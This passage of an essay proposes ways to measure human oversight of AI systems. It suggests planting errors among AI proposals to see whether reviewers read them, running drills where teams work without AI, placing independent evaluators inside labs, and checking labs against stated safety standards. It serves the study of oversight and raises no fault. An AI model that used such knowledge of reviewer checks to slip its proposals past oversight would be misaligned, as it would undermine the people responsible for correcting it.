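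A company could test how well vetoes work by listing the decisions that need a person's approval and recording how often reviewers reject or change what an AI system proposes. A low rejection rate may mean that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them. Planting a few errors among the proposals and recording how long each reviewer spends on them would help to distinguish the two.

It is harder to measure whether work continues when a partner withdraws, because few organisations want to find out. A laboratory could choose a set of tasks in advance and randomly assign some teams to do them without AI for a fortnight. Other teams could give up only one company's models, which would distinguish dependence on a supplier from dependence on AI in general. Repeating the exercise every year with similar tasks would show whether people's own abilities were declining. A company facing close competition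 may refuse to set aside the time. Hospitals and city governments have a better reason to try, since many already practise for power cuts.

These measures may disagree. A company's reviewers might catch every planted error while its teams get very little done without AI. Averaging the measures would hide this, as averaging hid differences between cities in the study of eleven school systems, so it would be better to report each result separately.

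Outsiders also need a way to check the results. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would help if the evaluators could also publish the evidence behind their conclusions, which METR mostly could not do.

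The most direct measure is whether people complete the goals they set. Researchers would have to record the goals and what would count as success in advance. They could start with Anthropic's delay. If the company states which security and alignment standards it intends to meet, evaluators can check in January whether it has met them before pretraining begins.
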